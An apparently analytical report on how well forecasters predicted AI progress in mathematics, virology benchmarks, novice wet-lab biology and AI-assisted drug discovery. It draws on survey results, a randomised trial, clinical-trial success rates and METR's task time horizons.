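For weather, Epoch AI gave a timeline of expected developments without a fitted curve. AI was already beating physical models by 10 to 30% on important variables. Epoch AI expected the next gains to come from better probabilities, especially for rare events such as hurricanes, and from new sources of observations. ECMWF's work in 2026 on forecasting directly from observations fits this expectation, but the projection included no target score, so almost any progress would have been compatible with it.

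### What stands between a score and its use

Epoch AI rated four obstacles to using AI in each field. In this version of its table, "fine" means that the obstacle is manageable, "risk" that it could prevent adoption, and "clear" marks a more confident judgement:

| Field | Reliability | Fitting into existing work | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Clearly fine | Clearly fine | Clearly fine | Clearly fine |
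| Mathematics | Fine | Unknown | Clearly fine | Fine |
| Predicting molecules | Clear risk | Clearly fine | Clearly fine | Clear risk |
| Desk research in biology | Risk | Fine | Clearly fine | Fine |
| Weather | Unknown | Clearly fine | Fine | Fine |

The differences come mostly from how quickly someone can detect a mistake. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, but a chemist may need weeks in the laboratory to discover that a predicted structure is wrong. Training data is also easier to produce for programming, because developers can generate exercises on a computer, while new measurements of molecules require experiments. The researchers did not expect cost to prevent adoption in any of the fields, partly because the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling at least tenfold a year. The table does not include every delay, and the researchers expected few if any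 drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025.

In mathematics, Epoch AI was unsure whether mathematicians would have to write formal proofs that a computer can check, which few did. By autumn 2026, models were translating their own proofs into Lean, so this obstacle shrank faster than the table suggests. The new difficulty is for people to understand proofs that are correct but far too long to read.

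### A task without a curve

A sigmoid fitted only to scores of zero is not useful for forecasting, because any curve that starts to rise late enough will pass through them. Scores of zero in 2023, 2024 and 2025, for example, are compatible with success in 2026 or in 2060. Epoch AI therefore limited its projections to tasks with visible progress and called the result a minimum. It gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task outside the method.

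The researchers thought it plausible that AI would do this before 2030 but gave no date. For mathematics, they projected an assistant that would fill in the details of a proof sketch, look up known results and help to formalise arguments. The mathematicians they cited disagreed widely about anything beyond that. One of them, Richard Borcherds, had guessed that AI would overtake humans at mathematical research in "about ten years or so".

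The example was out of date within a year. The Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, and OpenAI published two further results about prime numbers with the release of GPT-6 Astra. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the bound to 240, and Astra helped bring it down to 186. The model also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, part of which had not changed for over 80 years. The bound of 186 is a substantial new theorem, but OpenAI says that Astra "helped" with it, so a strict judge might not count it as unaided.

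Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this ability, a set of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. Forecasters will be able to fit a curve to the scores, but AI had solved other open Erdős problems before the benchmark appeared.

Individual successes gave some warning before any benchmark did. The 2025 report describes several new mathematical results that experts found with AI, though each took a great deal of human preparation. A forecaster who looked only at benchmark scores would have ignored these results.

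Learning from experience may now be a similar case. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models play a complex board game repeatedly and so far show little sign of improving. Given what happened with theorems, these results are not enough to conclude that the ability is many years away.

### The survey forecasts for 2025

Human forecasters can add judgement to a trend, and a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, tested how well they do it. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the best scores on five benchmarks a year later. Most of those with experience in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

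| Benchmark | Best score at the time, including o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These forecasts were far more accurate than those Hypermind's participants made for MATH in 2021, partly because the best score on MATH was very low at the time. The respondents were also unusually optimistic about AI, and optimism was mostly right that year. Even so, four of the five results were above the median forecast.

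The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI identifies two likely reasons from the forecasters' written explanations. Some forecasters based their predictions on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected companies not to disclose high scores, because skill at these tasks suggests that a model could carry out cyberattacks.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark for which the forecast was too high. Respondents forecast a score close to saturation, noting that scores tend to climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve and that companies were competing hard on this benchmark. The record rose by only nine points from o3's level. Near the top of the curve, scores rise more slowly even if the underlying improvement doesn't slow, and faulty questions slow them further.

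Disagreement about the more distant future had little to do with these forecasts. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores but were about as accurate as people who expected a longer wait. Some forecasters with long timelines also expect fast progress on benchmarks, but think the scores are a weaker guide to performance on real work.

### Do the scores overstate usefulness?

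Benchmark tasks have to be easy to grade, which makes them tidier than real research. RE-Bench gives a model one well-defined task with quick feedback, while a working AI researcher handles several projects and a huge codebase. FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check, so a model may sometimes find them by brute-force calculation, without the reasoning that a proof would need. Companies also train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks.

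Epoch AI accepted all of this but replied that the same had been true of earlier benchmarks. Developers overfitted their models to those tests too, yet by the time models solved them, the models had become more capable at related work. If today's scores are inflated, the projected dates will be too early but still informative, as long as some of the progress is real.

Results in mathematics in 2026 support this reply. The model that nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier also contributed to new theorems, so its score did not come only from brute calculation or training for the test. Revenue also supports it. The survey's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the models useful sooner than this optimistic group had expected.

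The reply is less convincing about how useful a model is at a given score. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI agents' work with that of paid professionals on real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis. Claude Fable 5, which scored 88% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, matched or beat the professional on only 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test began. Most of the projects are not scientific, but they show that a model can be good at solving stated problems and still usually fall short of professionals in delivering finished work.

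Forecasting is also harder because many old benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes many of them as saturated, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It argues that no new test can still be text-only, short, easy to mark, and solvable by human experts but not by AI. Longer tasks and tasks that need human judges are closer to real research, but they cost more to run, so forecasters may have fewer scores from which to project a trend.

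One alternative is to give models ordinary work and see whether the result is good enough. A researcher at Epoch AI tried this with tasks from their own job, and the institute repeated the test on a larger scale in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the institute gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of them, not even the two ranked highest on its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

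Epoch AI had allowed for such a gap in its 2025 report. It projected near-perfect scores on many benchmarks by 2030, but its starting estimate was that AI would make researchers 10 to 20% more productive in work away from the laboratory bench. It based this estimate on studies of programmers using earlier AI tools. Six of the seven studies it cited found gains of 20 to 70%, but the most rigorous found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI.

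## Laboratory biology, where written tests and bench work gave opposite surprises

Around the start of 2025, most of a group of experts and superforecasters predicted that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written test until after 2030, but a model matched one by April 2025. Later that year, most of a group with similar expertise greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners with practical laboratory work.

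### A written test for virologists

The earlier forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (the prevention of accidents and misuse involving dangerous organisms) and 22 superforecasters. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

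The main question was about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3% in 2028, or 1.5% if AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Respondents also mostly expected AI to reach this milestone, and several others, between 2030 and 2040.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety. Dozens of virologists contributed to its 322 questions, which ask what has gone wrong in an experiment and are meant to be hard to answer with a web search. Each question lists several statements, and a respondent gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and no false ones.

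To set a human baseline, the test's developers gave virologists questions from their own specialties and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that o3 beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields.

All-or-nothing marking makes these scores look low and the gap between them look large. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Raising the 74% to 85% doubles the score to 44%. A forecaster who had heard only that the test measured expert skill could easily have imagined experts scoring 80%.

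The forecasting question was about the best of five teams, so individual scores did not settle it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the researchers tested the teams only after seeing how much weight experts gave this milestone. They found that AI had already reached it.

### Wrong about the present

Anyone forecasting this milestone had to estimate how well the team would do, how well current models were doing and how fast the models were improving:

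wait = (team's score − best model's score) ÷ yearly gain

Suppose a forecaster guessed that the team would score 80%, that the models scored 20%, and that the models would gain 10 points a year. The forecaster would expect the models to match the team in six years. If the team would really score 45% and the models already scored 35%, the models would catch up in one year at the same rate. The forecast would be five years off even though the forecaster had judged the pace of AI correctly.

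Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. On the virology test's text-only questions, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. If scores grew at a steady rate, they doubled about every 14 months, and the best models probably matched the average expert early in 2024, most of a year before the survey.

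SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says the test's developers had not expected to find that models began to surpass experts a year earlier. The respondents could hardly have known this either. But a top team is harder to beat than an average virologist, so models may not have reached the milestone until after the respondents answered, though perhaps only a few months after.

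### The novice trial and its forecasts

A model that outscores virologists on a written test may not be able to help a beginner do laboratory work. The research nonprofit Active Site tested this in a randomised trial from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on a set of standard tasks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. The team picked these models for their scores on written tests, including the virology test and ProtocolQA.

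Participants received goals but no instructions, and the scientists who judged their work did not know who had used AI. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts. The trial's planners had also assumed success rates in order to decide how many people to recruit:

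| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, mainly because they expected most novices to fail. The virologists' biggest mistake was expecting almost a third of novices to succeed without AI. But they came closest of the groups in the table on the ratio, which measures how much AI helps.

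Specialists overrated beginners, possibly because people who do this work every week forget how hard it was to learn. This would be the reverse of the bias Christiano saw in himself when he overestimated how hard mathematics would be for machines. Superforecasters may also have benefited from expecting little of AI in general, although the same habit had made their forecasts of the olympiad gold medal worse.

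Overestimates also compound when success requires several steps. If a novice has a 50% chance at each of three equally hard, independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 12.5%; at 65% per task, it is 27%. These are almost exactly the median forecasts. The actual results correspond to about 40% per task without AI and 37% with it. The real tasks were neither equally hard nor independent, but the arithmetic shows how moderate overestimates for each task could lead to a fivefold overestimate for all three.

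Hong and colleagues point to another base rate that forecasters could have used. People who predict the results of social science experiments tend to overestimate the effect being tested.

### How much nine people can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

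The forecasts for the AI group were still clearly too high. If the true success rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, about 12 of the 77 should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about 1 in 300. The median forecast of 27% was even further off. The 12% forecast for the group without AI may have been only slightly too high, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about one time in eleven.

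The trial gives a much less precise estimate of the ratio. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by two and a half. The ratio of about 2.3 implied by the median forecasts is inside that range. Because there were far fewer successes than the planners had expected, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

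The ranking of the forecasters is uncertain too. For the AI group, the virologists' median was 40%, compared with 20% for everyone else, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time if the groups did not differ. The evidence for other differences between groups was weaker. When Parry and colleagues randomly resampled the forecasters many times, the superforecasters came out lowest, the biosecurity experts next and the virologists highest in more than 75% of the samples, so this order is likely but not certain. All of the forecasts also concerned a single trial.

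### Knowing the answer and doing the work

AI looked more helpful on individual tasks than in the main result. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, counting two outside the core set. The largest gap was in keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. People with AI reached this goal about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

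AI helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks done entirely on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline.

The usual explanation for the difference is tacit skill, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words, but this explanation doesn't fit all of the evidence. In its favour, both groups in the bench trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. However, advisers had expected keeping cells alive to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill, and more than half of the people without AI managed it.

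Bad advice was a larger part of the problem than it first seemed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It looked at a planning step in which participants chose materials and a method, which needed no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right materials. Many of the 56 had also requested extra materials, and only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

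Twelve people then finished the task. The success rate for the manual work is 21% if measured against the 56, which makes hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, but 41% if measured against the 29. The higher figure may overstate how well the average beginner would do, since people who plan well may also be better with their hands. Even so, about half of the 56 failed before their manual skill could matter, at a step where a model should have been most useful.

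Novices also got less out of the models than they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment may be the quickest way to ask what went wrong. A beginner may follow a wrong answer for days, whereas an expert can notice it and ask a better question. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at keeping cells alive, the only task with enough successes to check. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models alone often did better than novices using them.

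Time also limited the trial. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, so with longer to work it might have finished more than the other group. But both groups might also have stopped at the same difficult stages.

Some of the gap between knowing and doing remains even when a task involves no bench work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted earlier results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had not used it. A laboratory's choice is not always the best one, so 100% may not be the right target. But the agents had to decide for themselves which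 evidence mattered, and question-and-answer tests leave out that judgement. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw data for a similar reason, because tests that use charts chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

### What the forecasters changed

Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

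That starting figure matches the 0.3% from the survey at the start of the year, even though AI had since equalled the team of virologists, a milestone that the earlier experts had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the respondents and the definition of an outbreak differed. It still suggests that a milestone can seem more alarming before it happens than after, and that planners should be careful with forecasts of what the risk will be if AI reaches a given capability.

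The forecasters also predicted how the AI group would do if someone repeated the trial with newer models:

| Repeat in | Lowest quarter of forecasters, at most | Median | Highest quarter, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 7% | 7.5% |
| 2030 | 8% | 11% | 15% |

Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices to succeed with the AI of 2025. Afterwards, the median forecast for the AI of 2030 was 11%. That is a very large revision, given that only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. The new forecast also implies that five years of progress will add only a few percentage points.

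The forecasts for 2026 also agree too closely to be a useful guide to the result. In a group of 77, five is the only number of successes that falls between 6% and 7.5%. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a repeat would produce five successes only about 18% of the time. The forecasters had seen the result and one another's answers, which probably made their forecasts more alike.

There is already some reason to think 7% is low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes that had misled participants, and coped better with badly written prompts. If all 60 people at the planning step had chosen correctly and 41% of them had gone on to succeed, about 25 would have finished that task instead of 12. This calculation is optimistic and covers only one of the three core tasks, so it does not give a new overall forecast. But better models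 could prevent wrong choices at the planning step without any improvement in the novices' manual skill.

Active Site intends to repeat the trial, but no repeat appears to have been published by early December 2026. A METR researcher helped run the first trial, and METR recommends a new one every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions, but it took four people more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial, so the AI systems it tested were out of date by the time the results came out.

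## Drug discovery and the length of clinical trials

A new drug has to pass clinical trials that take about ten years, however quickly AI designs it. Forecasters predicting when an AI-designed drug will be approved must add this delay to the design date and allow for the chance that the drug fails before approval.

### From target to approval

Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. They look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, improve the molecule, and test it in cells and animals (preclinical testing). Then they test it in people. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the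 evidence.

Murphy and colleagues gave the LEAP panel average durations from an industry analysis of 6,151 successful moves from one stage to the next. Epoch AI puts the failure rate at about 50% in each phase. Together, these figures give a forecast for a drug that enters Phase 1 at the start of 2027:

| Stage | Average duration | Ends in | Chance of passing every phase so far |
|---|---|---|---|
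| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Spring 2029 | 50% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Late 2032 | 25% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | Early 2036 | 12.5% |
| Filing and review | 1.3 years | Mid-2037 | 12.5% |

The last row is slightly optimistic because it assumes that the regulator approves every drug that passes Phase 3. Epoch AI uses a shorter total of eight years, which would bring approval forward to the start of 2035. This drug has no median approval date because there is a seven-in-eight chance that it never reaches the market.

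### Many candidates

A company with several candidates has much better odds. If each has a chance p of approval and they succeed or fail independently, then for n candidates:

chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate independently has a 12.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% with five candidates, 74% with ten and 93% with twenty. Adding candidates does little to bring forward the date of the first success, though, because every candidate has to go through the same trial phases.

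Assuming that drug candidates succeed or fail independently can overstate the chance that at least one is approved. Suppose ten candidates all act on the same new target, which has a 50% chance of having nothing to do with the disease. If the target does matter, each candidate has a 25% chance of approval. Each candidate's overall chance is still 12.5%, but the chance of at least one approval is 47%, compared with 74% if the candidates were independent. A company that uses one AI system to choose all of its targets might have a similar problem without knowing it.

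### Do AI-derived drugs pass more often?

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Boston Consulting Group study, which Murphy and colleagues summarised for the panel. By December 2023, 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed Phase 1, and 80–90% of them had succeeded, compared with 40–65% for the industry in the past. In Phase 2, their success rate was about 40%, no better than usual. None had results from Phase 3, where the historical success rate is about 58%.

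Success rates for drugs in general are also uncertain. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes lower figures for Phases 2 and 3 from the FDA. The choice of figures changes the answer a great deal:

| Rates used | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | One candidate | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's round figures | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 74% |
| FDA's figures | 70% | 33% | 25–30% | 6% | 48% |
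| AI-derived drugs, usual Phase 3 rate | 85% | 40% | 58% | 20% | 89% |

If the Phase 1 rate in the last row were 50%, a candidate's chance of approval would be 12%. The better early results would therefore raise the number of approvals by 70% if the later rates stayed the same. They would also make development more expensive, because 51 of every 100 candidates would fail in Phase 2 instead of 30, after the company had paid for a larger trial.

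The advantage in Phase 1 is probably not just luck. A success rate of 80–90% means 20 or 21 of the 24 molecules passed, and if the true rate were 65%, 20 or more would pass only about 4% of the time. But Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and a safe molecule can still be ineffective. Even a perfect prediction of how tightly a drug binds, which AI was far from making in 2024, would not show that blocking the protein helps the patient. Phase 2 tests whether it does, and the AI-derived drugs did no better than others in that phase.

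### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

LEAP uses a strict definition of an AI-discovered drug, which requires that its development made significant use of AI in a process that "would likely not have occurred without post-2022 AI capabilities". Most of the 24 molecules in the Boston study can't meet this definition. They had finished Phase 1 by the end of 2023, and that phase alone takes more than two years on average, so their developers must have found most of them before 2022. One panellist noticed the mismatch and guessed from the choice of study that the institute meant something broader.

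No drug that fits even a loose definition had full FDA approval by late 2026. At least two early candidates had already failed, one in Phase 1 and the other in Phase 2. The table shows three of the most advanced drugs, along with Isomorphic Labs' first candidate for comparison. The approval dates are estimates that assume success, and add the average 1.3 years for filing and review to the expected date of the Phase 3 results:

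| Drug | What AI contributed | Position in late 2026 | Possible approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Machine learning with physical simulation, for a known target | FDA decision due in March 2027 | 2027 |
| GB-0895, for severe asthma | Improved an antibody's binding and how long it lasts in the body | Phase 3, results due in late 2028 or early 2029 | 2030 |
| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | Both the target and the molecule | Phase 3, results due in October 2029 | Early 2031 |
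| Isomorphic Labs' first drug | Design of the molecule | Not yet in trials | 2035–2037 |

The definition can therefore move the forecast by up to ten years without any change in the technology or the trials.

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval of the drugs credited to AI, but it has the weakest claim to that description. Nimbus Therapeutics used simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the Japanese company Takeda then ran the drug's final trials. Nimbus's head of research objects to calling a compound identified in 2020 the "first AI-approved drug". The drug does look effective. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients in 16 weeks, compared with 14% for a rival pill that acts on the same protein.

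Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, targets a protein called TNIK, which the company identified using generative AI. According to one of the trial's lead investigators, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial lasted only 12 weeks and split its patients among several groups, so each group was small. Phase 3 will follow about 320 patients in China for a year.

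If GB-0895 and rentosertib each have the usual 58% chance in Phase 3, there is an 82% chance that at least one succeeds. A forecaster who counts either drug as AI-discovered should expect an approval around 2030 or 2031, even if zasocitinib does not count. But rentosertib's trial is entirely in China, so Chinese approval may come first, and a question about FDA approval could stay open longer.

### Dates that companies gave

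In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, said the company's first clinical trials of AI-designed drugs would begin by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). He told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" about 2025 and had meant preclinical trials, which the company had begun (Quartz, 2026). On that reading he met his target, but preclinical trials involve no patients, so a forecast of human trials based on his original statement would still have been wrong.

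The second date was also in doubt by mid-November. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion investment, it reported good preclinical results and described its first programmes as heading "towards clinical trials", but gave no date. The investment brought its total funding to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), so lack of money is unlikely to explain the delay. The company had announced a much more accurate design system, IsoDDE, in February, but its first trial kept slipping. The accuracy of the software was therefore a poor guide to when the trial would start.

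Isomorphic may not control how quickly its drugs advance after a first trial. Fortune (2025) reported that the company aims eventually to license its own candidates to others after early-stage trials, and a partner with other priorities could speed up a drug or shelve it.

In December 2025, Takeda planned to start applying for approval of zasocitinib in its 2026 financial year (AJMC, 2025). It kept to that schedule, and the FDA had accepted the application by September 2026. This schedule was much easier to forecast because Takeda already had its Phase 3 results and only the paperwork remained. If the FDA decides in mid-March, its decision will have come about 15 months after those results, which is almost exactly the industry average.

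A lead investigator for rentosertib expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3, if all goes well. The first patient received the drug in September 2026, so approval would come between September 2029 and September 2030. But the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, a month after the earliest of those approval dates. Even approval in September 2030 would leave only 11 months for analysis, filing and review.

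### LEAP's forecasts

LEAP asked what share of the sales of recently approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. "Recently approved" means approved in the year of the forecast or the year before. The table gives each group's median forecast and its quartiles:

| Group and year | Lowest quarter, at most | Median | Highest quarter, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2027 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
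| Experts, 2030 | 2.2% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, 2040 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Superforecasters, 2040 | 15% | 45% | 70% |
| Public, 2040 | 6.9% | 15% | 30% |

The 2027 result may depend almost entirely on whether zasocitinib counts. The panel's background material put a new drug's average sales at $600 million in its third year, and implied about $230 million in its first. If around 100 drugs qualify and each earns roughly the first-year amount, the total is $23 billion. Some analysts think zasocitinib could eventually earn $5 billion a year. A typical drug earns 20% of its peak in its first year, so nine and a half months of sales in 2027 might bring in $0.8 billion, or about 3% of the total. That estimate is probably too high, because the $5 billion depends on approval for other diseases and the rival pill has sold slowly. Still, counting zasocitinib could move the result from zero to almost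 twice the median forecast. Under LEAP's definition, it should not count, because the compound dates from 2020.

Drugs already in trials provide a check on the 2030 forecast. The Boston study counted 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials at the end of 2023. If each has a 12.5% chance of approval, about eight should be approved. If all 67 had entered Phase 1 between 2020 and 2023, average durations would bring those eight to market between mid-2030 and mid-2034, at about two a year. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, so two would be 4% of the total, close to the experts' forecast of 5%. Some of the 67 were already past Phase 1, so any approvals among them should come sooner. But this calculation uses the broad definition, and under the strict one the share in 2030 will probably be near zero.

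A different kind of error shows up in one panellist's written reasoning. The panellist started from a base rate of 9% of drugs entering trials being AI-discovered and concluded that slightly more than 9% of approvals would be AI-discovered ten years later. The background material actually said that of 160 AI drug programmes, 15 had reached trials. That is 9% of AI programmes, which is no guide to AI's share of all trials. The method itself is sound and can be written as:

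AI share of approvals = a·s ÷ (a·s + (1 − a)·r)

If AI-discovered drugs made up 9% of the drugs entering trials, and 20% of them succeeded compared with 12% of other drugs, they would account for 14% of approvals. At the same success rates, they would account for 63% of approvals if they made up half of the drugs entering trials.

This also helps to explain the forecasts for 2040. At 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval, the drugs that count in 2040 will mostly enter trials between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The outcome therefore depends largely on how many drug companies are using AI by the end of this decade. If nearly all of them are, most new drugs could count as AI-discovered even if AI has not made them any better. Many of the more optimistic panellists argued that AI would become a standard tool, while others thought the industry too slow to change. The superforecasters expected the AI-discovered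 share of new drugs to be almost twice as large as the experts did, though they were rarely the more optimistic group about AI.

A forecast of sales is more uncertain than a forecast of approvals, because one very successful drug could account for most of the total, while a dozen AI-discovered treatments for rare diseases might add little to it.

### Are the drugs of 2030 already in trials?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that drugs that would be approved in 2030 were probably already in trials, so any AI that helped to discover them was several years old. If a drug takes eight years to go from its first trial to approval, one approved at the end of 2030 would have entered Phase 1 at the end of 2022, about when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

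The argument is strong for a typical drug but weaker for the fastest ones. Zasocitinib will have taken about seven years to go from an identified compound to an FDA decision, including the preclinical work. A compound found in 2023 that moved as quickly could be approved in 2030. But it would have to be well into human trials by now, so forecasters can look for it in trial registries.

Better drug candidates could also shorten trials. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. GB-0895's two Phase 3 trials are each due to enrol 786 people between January 2026 and the first half of 2028. Enrolling a quarter as many at the same rate would take over a year and a half less. But regulators also want large trials to find rare side effects, and a trial of a year-long treatment still has to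 follow patients for a year.

Changes in regulation could save more time. Some of LEAP's panellists mentioned emergency authorisation during a crisis and support from both American parties for faster approval, while others expected disruption at the FDA to slow approval. Epoch AI points to mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can update each year without repeating the whole approval process. If regulators treated AI-designed drugs similarly, only the first drug in each family would face the full delay. Some panellists also hoped that simulations of how a drug behaves in the body could streamline trials, but regulators would first need evidence that the simulations were reliable.

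Trials are the smaller part of the delay when it is measured from the start of research on a new target. Epoch AI cites a study that found a median of 28 years between that point and the first clinical trial. Trials and approval add eight years, for a total of 36. If AI cut the 28 years to two, the total would fall to ten, and trials and approval would still take eight of those years.

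## AI that carries out whole research projects and the range of estimates

An AI system that could do research on its own is the broadest milestone forecasters try to date, because it might shorten the decades of work that typically come before a new drug's first clinical trial, and the equivalent work in other sciences. The system would have to choose a worthwhile question, run the experiments or calculations, notice when something had gone wrong, and produce a result that other people could check.

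No benchmark tests whether AI can carry out a whole research project. Forecasters rely mainly on the length of tasks AI can complete and on what AI companies report about their own research, where agents already do a lot of the work.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a set success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For OpenAI's o3, it was around 110 minutes.

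METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the fall:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

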